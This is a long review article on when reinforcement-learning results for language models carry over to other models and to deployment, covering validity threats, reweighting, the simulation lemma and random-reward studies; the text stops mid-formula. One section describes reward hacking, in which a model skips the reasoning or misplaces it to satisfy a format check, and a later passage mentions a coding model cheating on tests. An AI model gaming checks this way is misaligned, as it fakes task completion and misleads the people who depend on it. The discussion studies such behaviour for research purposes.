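# When results of reward-based training carry over to other AI systems and to deployment

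## Reward-based training and the meaning of external validity

Reward-based training, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning, scores what an AI system does and makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. It has produced programs that play board games and controllers for walking robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training language models. In experimental methodology, an effect found in one setting has external validity for a second setting if it holds there too.

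External validity matters whenever someone trains a model with rewards, sees it improve or misbehave, and draws a conclusion about a larger model, another task or a deployed product. The source is the system and setting in which the result arose, and the target is the system and setting to which someone applies it. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on what the training did in the source, how the target differs, and how much someone wants to claim about the target.

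### The training loop

Reward-based training adjusts a policy, which is a rule that takes in a situation and outputs an action. The policy is now usually a neural network. Training repeats a loop in which the policy acts, receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make rewarded actions more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, as long as somebody can score the actions the policy tries.

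In games and robotics the policy often starts from scratch. Its parameters are random, its first moves are flailing, and nearly everything it comes to do well it owes to the reward. A language model has a longer history. Developers first train a network to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and this gives them a base model, which already writes, calculates and programs to some degree before any reward arrives. The feedback differs too. A game has an opponent who replies, and a robot has a floor that may be slippery, whereas *RL in Name Only?* points out that the usual formal treatment of language-model training makes the "state" after each step nothing more than the text so far. (A model that can call a search engine gets some of the outside world back.)

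The reward for a language model comes from either a trained reward model or a a program that checks the answer. For much of what people want from a chatbot, no program can test quality, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. Its score serves as the reward. Other tasks allow a verifiable reward, which a program computes by a check. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list unit tests for software, exact matches for mathematics and checks of citations against retrieved documents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), verifiable rewards remove the need to train a reward model and avoid the cost and subjectivity of collecting human preferences.

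With a verifiable reward the loop is easy to follow, and *ReSyn* (2026) sets it out plainly. Draw a question and let the model write several candidate answers. Run the checking program, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Then change the parameters so that the answers marked 1 become likelier and the answers marked 0 less likely, and draw the next question. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) states the aim of the whole procedure as an average reward to maximise. Written out in sums, that average is

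$$J(\theta)=\sum_{x}\mathcal{P}(x)\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y,a_x)$$

Here $x$ is a problem, say in mathematics, and $a_x$ is its reference answer. Problems are drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{P}$. The model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $r$ is the reward. The inner sum is an average over the model's responses to one problem, and the outer sum is an average over problems. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $J(\theta)$ as large as possible.

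The outer average covers only $\mathcal{P}$, so the objective does not depend on how the model handles other kinds of problems. The inner average covers responses that the model itself produces. An answer it never writes never earns a reward, so the results of training depend partly on the base model. How much they depend on it is disputed. Tu and colleagues review evidence that base models close much of the gap to their reward-trained versions when both get the same number of attempts per question, which suggests that training mainly helps a model find sooner what it could already find. They also review longer, more carefully controlled training runs that reportedly produced solutions that sampling from the base model alone did not reach.

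The choice of algorithm also affects the results. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a very simple test with two actions that are equally good on average, so an update rule should not favour either. REINFORCE, a classic rule from 1992, did not. GRPO, a popular rule for language models that scores each answer against others to the same question, drifted towards whichever action the base model had already favoured.

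A model can also earn its reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), a model was rewarded for putting a correct answer between two prescribed markers. It was meant to reason first and then answer, but it began giving the answer early, without detailed reasoning, or putting its reasoning outside the prescribed place. The check was strict and the answers could be correct, but the check did not cover everything the designers cared about. Mechanical checks can have this gap, just as reward models can.

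### Results, and four ways in which they fail

The result that may carry over to other systems or to deployment is a causal effect, meaning the difference the training makes compared with the same system without it. A trained model's score alone does not show this difference. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines such effects relative to one complete training set-up, which covers everything that determines the trained model: base model, data, environments, algorithm, settings and prompts. Strictly speaking, changing the set-up therefore creates a new effect to measure.

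König and colleagues sort the ways a claimed effect can mislead using four kinds of validity from a textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, long a standard work on experiments in the social sciences. One is external validity. The other three concern only the setting where the result was obtained, and a result that isn't valid there leaves no effect to carry over to other settings.

A result is statistically valid if it is reliable rather than a product of chance. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition for school students, is a popular test of mathematical ability, but it has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this test and two others, changing only the random seed, the number from which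 a computer generates its random draws. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Several published methods of reward training had started from the same small model, and their gains on AIME all fell within the range over which that model's own score varied. Chance also affects training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of one 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, whose scores differed by more than any change of data or method in the study had produced. All three models nevertheless reasoned entirely in Greek and at much the same length. This was a fine-tuning experiment, so it is only suggestive for reward training.

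A study of reward training has internal validity if it can show that the training caused the difference. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reward training and found that most had given the untrained models scores well below those in the official releases of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a clumsy prompt lowers the score before training, part of the apparent gain comes from correcting the measurement. The same problem arises when researchers allow the trained model many attempts at each question and its base model only a few. Such a study may still describe accurately what happened, but it cannot support a claim about what the training did.

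Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what a claim is about, such as "reasoning". Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer for 58 per cent of these truncated problems, but for none of those from AIME 2025, a newer set. The most likely explanation is that the older problems were in its training data, in which case a high score on them is partly evidence of memory. Tu and colleagues also compared two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on factual questions. The ordinary model left 2,492 unanswered and the reward-trained model only 63, yet on the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4 and 17.1 per cent respectively. In such a case, the count of correct answers can rise because the model attempts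 questions it would otherwise have left unanswered.

A result can be entirely correct for the models and tasks tested and still lack external validity, because it may not hold for others. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects some startling claims about language models, including that a single training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that the reward need not be very accurate. Each claim may be true of the models and tasks on which it was first observed. The paper traces the conflicting conclusions in this literature to the match between model and task. The original experiments therefore don't establish that these claims hold for reward-based training in general.

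However, a failed repetition does not by itself show a failure of external validity. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, a work of political methodology, Slough and Tyson (2025) separate two reasons why a second study may disagree with the first even when chance plays no part. The effect may differ between the settings, or the studies may have made different comparisons or measured the outcome differently. They prove that researchers can distinguish these two reasons only if the studies use the same comparisons and measures, and that adding more studies without matching them can make the problem worse. This condition is hard to meet in research on reward training, where papers freely vary their prompts, scoring rules and numbers of attempts.

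### Existence, direction and size

Claims about effects differ in strength. An existence claim is that an effect can occur at all, a direction claim is that training raises or lowers the outcome, and a size claim is that it does so by a certain amount. Slough and Tyson define formal counterparts to the last two. An effect has exact external validity if it is equal in the source and target settings, and sign-congruent external validity if it has the same sign in both. Exact external validity implies sign-congruent external validity, but not the reverse. For example, an effect of 20 points in the source and 2 in the target has the same sign in both, but is 90% smaller in the target.

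*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) contains all three kinds of claim in one experiment. The study trained a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, to answer questions using a search tool. It measured the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven sets of questions. Six of the seven were not used in training. (Strictly, a held-out test is one used neither in training nor in choosing the method.) The share was 0.092 before training and averaged between 0.271 and 0.307 afterwards, depending on the reward.

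One sound demonstration is enough to establish that a model with fewer than a billion parameters can learn a particular behaviour. This existence claim does not depend on the model's similarity to any other system, but it also does not show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. Failure to see an effect in a small model is weak evidence that larger ones lack it, because some behaviours emerge only above a certain scale, as König and colleagues note.

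The direction claim concerns the choice of reward. A reward for exact matches only, which the study took from an established recipe, performed worst of the three rewards with all three seeds, even on the exact-match score itself. The other two rewards gave partial credit, and their order changed with the seed, so the study makes no direction claim about them. Exact-match rewards might not come last in a model a hundred times larger. A model that starts at 0.092 rarely earns a reward for a perfect answer and so has little to learn from, while a stronger model would earn it often. If that is the mechanism, then initial ability is an effect modifier, a property of the system or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. Applying the ranking to another system therefore requires grounds for thinking that no such property reverses it there. The study cautiously concludes that small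 models need their own research on reward design, not a scaled-down copy of a large model's recipe.

The claim about the size of the gain needs much more support. Training roughly tripled the score, but a model that starts at 0.4 cannot triple its score on a scale that ends at 1. Predicting the gain for another model requires knowing every modifier that differs between the two models and how strongly each one affects the gain, or having reason to think the modifiers are all the same. The experiment covered one model, one training corpus and three seeds, which is little evidence for estimating these effects.

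### What a result may have to cross

Source and target can differ in many respects, and a few of them account for most of the trouble:

- Model family. Base models from different developers have learned from different text. In the test with truncated problems, a small model from Meta's Llama family completed 2.8 per cent where the Qwen model completed 58.
- Scale, in parameters, training data or computing power.
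- Task, as when training rewards mathematics and somebody hopes for better legal reasoning.
- Training set-up, down to the update rule and the wording of prompts.
- Class of system, for example from a game-playing agent trained from scratch to a language model.
- Test against use. Customers do not write like examiners.
- Simulation against reality, above all for robots.
- Human population. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which applies the same four kinds of validity to trials with human participants, warns that a finding from people practised in using AI may not hold for people who are new to it.

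A move from laboratory to product usually crosses several of these at once.

Running the experiment on the target itself would be safer than inferring the result, but hardly anyone can do this for the largest models. König and colleagues observe that training one now takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and developers have to settle design questions at a scale where they can train the model only once. A proper experiment would need several runs with the change and several without. To avoid that expense, developers experiment on smaller models and extrapolate, but these experiments cannot by themselves show that the extrapolation holds. Somebody has to train at the larger scale to check it.

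Researchers outside the large companies cannot run such training. They can compare released models, but those differ in many ways at once. Newer models tend to have both newer designs and training data closer to the tests, so comparing scores cannot separate the effects of the two. Developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret, and those who publish their models often don't disclose the composition of the training data. An outsider who wants to know whether a result from an open model applies to a commercial one may therefore be unable to list the differences between them.

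## The conditions under which a training effect carries over

Every target differs from its source in some way, so it is easy to warn that a result may not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complained in *External Validity* that the literature on the subject consisted mostly of such warnings, and that researchers preferred to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They wanted conditions that, if true, permit a researcher to carry an effect from one setting to another. The strictest condition requires the effect to be the same in both settings, while a looser one allows it to differ if someone has measured the reasons.

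### One set-up, one effect

König and colleagues supply the strict version. Let $\psi$ stand for a complete training set-up, $a$ for a change to it and $y$ for the outcome of interest. The effect of the change is

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi]$$

where $y(a)$ is the outcome with the change, $y(\varnothing)$ is the outcome without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever randomness the set-up leaves open. In a study of reward training, $a$ could be a thousand steps of training with a verifiable reward, $y$ a percentage on a mathematics test, and $\psi$ everything else about the model.

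Now let $\psi'$ be a cheaper set-up that stands in for $\psi$, such as the same recipe with a smaller model. König and colleagues call the stand-in externally valid, for this change and this outcome, if

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y;\psi')$$

In words, the change makes the same difference in both. The scores may be far apart. If training lifts a small model from 10 to 25 per cent and a large one from 60 to 75, the condition holds. It can also hold for one outcome, such as accuracy, and fail for another, such as the length of answers, so nobody can certify a small model as a good stand-in for all purposes. Only claims about the size of the effect require the two differences to be equal.

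Developers often assume that the effect changes predictably with scale, which is a weaker assumption than equality. For example, the best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually falls as models grow, and a rule fitted to small models can allow for that. König and colleagues point out that announcing such a rule, called a scaling law, usually amounts to claiming external validity across scale. Small models alone cannot establish that claim, because small runs provide only $\tau(a,y;\psi')$. Repeating them with more seeds makes that number more precise, but a curve through results at one, two and four billion parameters is compatible with any result at four hundred billion.

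Pooling results from many models doesn't remove the problem, because the average effect across set-ups reliably matches the effect in a particular target only if the effect is the same everywhere. If five model families gain 20 points from a method and five gain nothing, the average gain is 10 points, which is wrong for all ten families.

### Reweighting by the mix of tasks

Strict equality fails whenever source and target contain different mixes of cases, and sometimes a little arithmetic repairs the failure. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect may differ there. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, a researcher can keep the effect for each age and change only the weights:

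$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

The asterisk marks the target, $z$ is an age group, and $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets the treatment to $x$ instead of observing who takes it. The first factor under the sum comes from the experiment in the source. The other factor, $P^*(z)$, is the share of the target population in age group $z$, which can be found without an experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if it can be determined from the source's data and non-experimental observations of the target.

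For reward training, the groups can be kinds of task. Suppose (the figures are invented) that training adds 30 percentage points on tasks that the base model sometimes solves, and 2 points on tasks that it never solves. In the source, the base model sometimes solves 80 per cent of the tasks, and the average gain is

$$0.8\times 30+0.2\times 2=24.4$$

A company wants to use the same training for its own tasks, which are harder, and of which the base model sometimes solves only 20 per cent. It should expect

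$$0.2\times 30+0.8\times 2=7.6$$

Training improves performance on each kind of task by the same amount in both places, but the overall gain shrinks by more than two-thirds. Someone who used the 24.4 figure in a business plan would correctly expect a gain but greatly overestimate its size.

Whether this calculation is valid depends on causal relationships, which Pearl and Bareinboim represent in a selection diagram. The researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then adds a square pointing at every variable that may be produced differently in the source and the target. In the example, a square points at the mix of tasks. The score has no square, which represents the crucial assumption that, for a given kind of task, training produces its result in the same way in both places. Formally, the outcome must be independent of the squares once the treatment and the group are known.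 A very cautious researcher could add a square for every variable, but then nothing learned in the source could be applied to the target.

The formula therefore requires that the groups capture every effect modifier whose distribution differs between source and target, that the effect within each group be equal in both, and that every group in the target also occur in the source. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily a plausible grouping can give the wrong answer. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the researcher grouped people by their command of the language, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the outcome. If New Yorkers merely acquire the language younger, the Los Angeles average is already correct for New York, and reweighting would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the average does need correcting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researcher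 needs knowledge about the two cities that isn't in the data.

The figure of 30 can mislead in the same way. A base model may sometimes solve a task because it can reason its way to the answer, or because the task is multiple-choice and it guesses. If training adds 50 points on the reasoned tasks and 10 on the guessed ones, and the source contains equal numbers of both, the average gain is still 30. But if all of the company's sometimes-solved tasks are multiple-choice, its gain is $0.2\times 10+0.8\times 2=3.6$ points, less than half the forecast. If the gains were 70 and −10, the average would also be 30, but the company would lose 0.4 points. A researcher who records only whether the base model sometimes succeeds gets the same group average in all these cases, and a larger sample would only estimate that average more precisely.

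It also matters when the researcher forms the groups. Pearl and Bareinboim show that weighting by $P^*(z)$ gives the wrong answer if the treatment changes $z$, as when a drug prevents heart disease by changing a patient's cholesterol. Sorting tasks by how long the *trained* model thinks about them would be this kind of mistake, since training may change that length. Sorting them by the base model's success avoids this problem.

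Overlap is the requirement that the source contain every group in the target. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers routine debugging. After release, people start using the agent to migrate code from one system to another. Reweighting can correct for a change in the share of debugging tasks, but it cannot estimate the effect on migrations, however much data the experiment collected. Suppose that 30 per cent of the company's tasks are of a kind absent from the source, 20 per cent are tasks the base model sometimes solves, and the remaining 50 per cent are tasks it never solves. The familiar kinds contribute 7 points to the average gain. The unfamiliar kind could contribute anything from −30 to 30 points, so the data establish only that the average gain is between −23 and 37 points.

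### Small differences that compound

A policy that acts over many steps partly determines which situations it encounters next, whereas treating one patient in the Los Angeles trial does not change who comes to the clinic next. For example, a coding agent that misreads an error message may edit the wrong file, and its next twenty steps then take place in a program that never occurred in the source. A researcher therefore can't find the mix of situations by counting them in advance, as they could with patients.

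*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates the two ways in which the reward at step $t$ can differ between a simulator and reality:

$$r_t(p_t)-r_t^{\mathrm{sim}}(p_t^{\mathrm{sim}})=\big[r_t(p_t)-r_t^{\mathrm{sim}}(p_t)\big]+\big[r_t^{\mathrm{sim}}(p_t)-r_t^{\mathrm{sim}}(p_t^{\mathrm{sim}})\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of situations the policy encounters in reality, and $p_t^{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the distribution in the simulator. The left bracket is the response error, which arises when the same situations yield different rewards. The right bracket is the state-displacement error, which arises when the policy encounters different situations. Reweighting would remove the displacement error if we knew $p_t$, but the direct way to learn $p_t$ is to run the policy in the target.

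The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large the total difference can become. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments with the same possible situations and actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The return $V$ is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so distant rewards count for less, and $n=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is also the largest possible return. Let the expected rewards in the two environments differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any situation. Let the probabilities of the next situation differ by at most $\epsilon_T$, adding up the differences over all possible next situations. Then for every policy and every starting situation,

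$$|V-\hat V|\le n\,\epsilon_R+\tfrac12\,\gamma\,n^2\,\epsilon_T$$

The effect of an error in the second environment's rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of an error about what happens next grows with the square of that number. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward errors as the milder problem.

Lobel and Parr illustrate this with a pair of tiny environments. In one, the policy stays forever in a situation that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has a small probability at each step of slipping into a situation that gives no reward and has no exit. If the slip probability is 1 per cent, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the probability of staying falls by 0.01 and the probability of slipping rises by 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$, the return is 100 without slips and about 50 with them. If the second environment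 instead had no slips but gave a reward of 0.99 per step, the return would fall only from 100 to 99.

The original lemma overstates the danger, because it lets the same probability go astray again and again. Lobel and Parr derive the tightest possible limit,

$$|V-\hat V|\le n\left(1-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1+\tfrac12\,\gamma\,n\,\epsilon_T}\right)$$

and the environment with slips reaches it exactly. For $\epsilon_R=0$ and $\epsilon_T=0.02$, the two limits come out as follows.

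| Steps that matter (also the largest possible return) | Limit from the original lemma | Limit from Lobel and Parr | Lobel and Parr's limit as a share of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

A similar limit applies to an agent with a fixed number of steps. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), where the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a simulation error of $\varepsilon$ per step adds at most $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, capped at 1. With an error of 1 per cent and a hundred steps, the limit equals the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing.

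These limits apply to returns, and a training effect is the difference between the trained policy's return and the untrained policy's. Each return can shift between environments by up to the limit, so the effect can shift by up to twice the limit. With ten steps that matter, a gain of more than 1.7 out of a possible 10 is certain to stay positive in the other environment. With a hundred, the gain would have to exceed 99.5 out of a possible 100 to be certain of staying positive. Lobel and Parr likewise find that a policy trained to perfection in the wrong environment falls short of the best policy for the right one by at most twice the limit.

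All of these are worst cases. Real environments usually have ways out of a bad state, and an agent that notices its mistake can often recover, so a large limit does not mean the agent will fail. It does mean that a close match at each step is weak evidence of a close match over a long task. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* applies to simulators built from recorded data, and its limit grows as the policy being evaluated moves away from the policy that collected the data. Training changes the policy, so agreement between simulator and reality measured with an untrained system may be little evidence of agreement in the situations a trained system reaches.

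The simulation lemma matters less for a language model that writes a single answer, because each word is added to the text in the same way in source and target, and only the questions and the reward can differ. Compounding becomes serious once the model uses tools or converses with people, who may react differently in the target. The lemma also does not cover repeating the training on another base model, because it compares the *same* policy in two environments. Two base models in one environment write different answers, earn different rewards, and each learn from their own. An early difference can therefore grow during training, and the lemma does not limit that growth.

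### The extrapolator's circle

Checking any of these conditions means studying the target, which extrapolation was supposed to avoid. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. To justify extrapolating from source to target, researchers have to show that the two are alike in the respects that matter to the effect. But showing that seems to require already knowing the effect in the target, which would make the source unnecessary. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* with research on language models in mind, and finds the circle more useful for understanding that research's difficulties than general discussion of models and their limits.

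Reweighting does not avoid this problem. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that it deals with differences in how common a modifier is, but populations can also differ in how strongly the modifier acts, or in whether the causal path exists at all. For example, extra lessons may help pupils in one school system and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who attends. Counting the pupils who take extra lessons doesn't reveal which effect the lessons have. In the invented example, the company can easily count the tasks that its base model sometimes solves, but it would have to train the model to confirm that training adds 30 points on them.

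Steel's reply is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the chain of causes in the source and then compares source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage through which the whole effect must pass. If that stage looks alike in both, any earlier differences evidently did not matter. His main case is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. No one could ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. Biochemists compared how the three species process the poison instead. The early steps were similar in all of them. In a later step, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not, and so the rat was the better model for humans. The comparison required human cells and no deliberate poisoning of anyone. (Khosrowi mentions that another philosopher,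 Julian Reiss, doubts whether even this case escaped the circle.)

Researchers can examine reward training in the same way, as a chain that runs from the base model's answers, through the check and the update, to the trained model's behaviour on other tasks. Differences are most likely in the base model and the check, and a developer can inspect both before any training by having the target's base model answer the questions and seeing which answers would earn the reward. This takes little work, and if no answer would earn anything, it can be enough to show that the effect won't carry over. But the comparison covers an early part of the chain, whereas Steel's argument works best for late stages. Two models that earn similar rewards at the outset may still generalise differently after training. A short trial run would test later stages, but it is also a small version of the experiment that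 the extrapolation was meant to replace.

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions a cause needs in order to work. Khosrowi's example of malaria nets illustrates this well, although he uses it for a different purpose. Free nets reduce infections only where people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. An official who wants to know whether the nets will help in a new district needs to find out whether people there will hang them, but she doesn't need to prove that the district resembles the old one in general.

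On the usual account of reward training, the support factors include a base model that sometimes writes an answer that earns reward and a check that favours right answers over wrong ones. Using such a list is far more practical than requiring overall similarity, and it suits claims about the direction of an effect. But researchers can easily overlook a factor that was present in every source experiment, because the data don't show what happens without it. Even when all the factors are present, they don't determine how large the effect will be.

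### Secret targets and future ones

These replies assume that someone can examine at least part of the target. An outsider studying a commercial model often has only the finished product. Without the base model, she cannot count the tasks that model sometimes solved, so she has no weights for the formula. If the company doesn't disclose its rewards, she also cannot check which answers earned them or go through a list of support factors.

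Khosrowi distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation. *Attributive* extrapolation asks what caused an effect already observed in the target, while *predictive* extrapolation asks what a cause will do in a target where nobody has tried it yet. The aflatoxin case was attributive. Researchers had records of people who had been exposed to the poison and had developed liver cancer, and they wanted to know whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was also common among these people. Someone who catches a commercial coding model cheating on its tests is in a similar position, if experiments on open models have shown that reward training can produce cheating. But the aflatoxin researchers knew who had been exposed. Someone who doesn't know which rewards the company used can say that reward training is a possible cause, but has little basis for saying that it was the actual one.

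People inside the company do know the missing facts, however. Khosrowi recommends such evidence, including reports from people with local knowledge, but warns that these people may have reasons to mislead. A company's account of its own training deserves the same caution. Still, if the company disclosed a few specifics, such as the kind of reward and the base model's success rate before training, an outsider could apply some of the tests above without access to the model.

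Disclosure cannot help when nobody has built the model yet. In this predictive case, Khosrowi argues, statistical data from the target are useless for comparing mechanisms, because a cause that has never operated has left no traces. Experience with earlier models could serve instead. König and colleagues expect researchers to learn over time which threats matter in practice. Scaling laws, for instance, predict a base model's error on text well but other outcomes less reliably. Khosrowi's objection to past cases also applies here, because using them requires assuming that the new case works by the same mechanism as the old ones, and that assumption is about as hard to support as the one it replaces.

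Reward training comes late in a language model's development, which eases this problem a little. Before it starts, a developer who already has the base model, the training tasks and the checks can measure the base model's success rates, look for kinds of task that the source lacked, and read the answers that would earn a reward. Khosrowi similarly suggests, for malaria, testing the insecticide on mosquitoes caught in the new district before handing out nets. Before the base model exists, even the developer has only plans and the record of earlier models. These can support an existence claim, and perhaps a direction claim if the sign has held across many different set-ups, but any figure for the size of the effect is a forecast.

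## Random rewards across model families

Research on verifiable rewards relies heavily on one family of models, Qwen, so it matters whether the results hold for other families. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, list several methods whose evidence came mainly or only from Qwen. They also trained Qwen models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer, and the models still became much better at mathematics. Llama models mostly did not, and neither did models from OLMo, a family whose training data is public.

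### Rewards from a coin toss

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained copies of it with GRPO on the same problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The first copy was rewarded for correct answers, and the second for matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts. The third was rewarded for putting any answer in a box, as the prompt requested, and the fourth for matching certain wrong answers. The fifth was rewarded according to a simulated coin toss, regardless of its answer.

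The untrained model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding the most frequent answer added 27.1, rewarding wrong answers added 24.1, rewarding by coin toss added 21.4, and rewarding any boxed answer added 13.8. Unlike the coin toss, the wrong answers may have carried some useful information, since many were close to the right ones and the model had to produce a readable answer to match them. Changing the chance of a random reward from one half to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 affected how fast the model improved, but it eventually gained 15 to 20 points at each of these settings. With a chance of zero, the model did not change, because the algorithm learns only from differences between rewards.

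Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly under every reward except the coin toss. The four Llama and two OLMo models nearly always stayed flat or got worse when the reward ignored correctness. The work still shows that a language model can improve on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, but the claim that language models generally do so failed the first time anyone tested other model families.

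The result was also weaker on newer questions. AIME 2025 was written after the training data for all these models had been collected. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, at most slightly more than one question is worth.

### How an uninformative reward can help

For each problem, GRPO lets the model write a group of answers and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

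$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{S_r}$$

Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If a coin flip decides each reward, every answer's average advantage is zero. When most answers are correct, most of the rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of the penalised ones, so this alone doesn't explain why random rewards help.

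Shao and colleagues suggest that a detail of the GRPO algorithm called clipping may explain the gain from random rewards. GRPO compares the current probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio of the two reaches $1+\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops pushing the probability up. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that the net effect is to strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, the gain was no longer reliable, and some runs improved by chance while others got worse. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but present clipping as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

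Strengthening a habit only raises the score if the habit is a good one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no means of running the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Coin-toss training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Had the accuracy of each style stayed the same, the new mix would have scored

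$$0.956\times 60.9+0.044\times 28.0\approx 59.5$$

which is a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain observed. The paper's own breakdown, averaged over several rewards, is similar: 58.3 per cent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

The same habit makes other models less accurate. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size, from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2 per cent of its answers and was right more often without it, so almost all of its gains from training came from giving up code, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by using it more.

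However, the use of code cannot fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500.

The role of clipping is even more contested. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on its effect and argue that it is too small to teach a model anything. They agree that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but find that less variety doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama models and on QwQ, a reasoning model related to Qwen, which contradicts the simple division between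 families. But Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards, and sometimes a decline. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Slough and Tyson warn about unmatched comparisons like these.

### Ability before training

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues propose that whether random rewards work depends on model–task alignment, meaning how well the base model can already do the task. They consider "Qwen on mathematics" too superficial a description of where random rewards work. If they are right, Qwen should lose its advantage on tasks it is bad at, and Llama should benefit from random rewards on tasks it is good at.

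They measure this ability by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, let the model write $n$ answers to each problem $x_i$ in a test $\mathcal D$, with $n\ge k$, and count the correct ones, $c_i$. Then

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x_i\in\mathcal D}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

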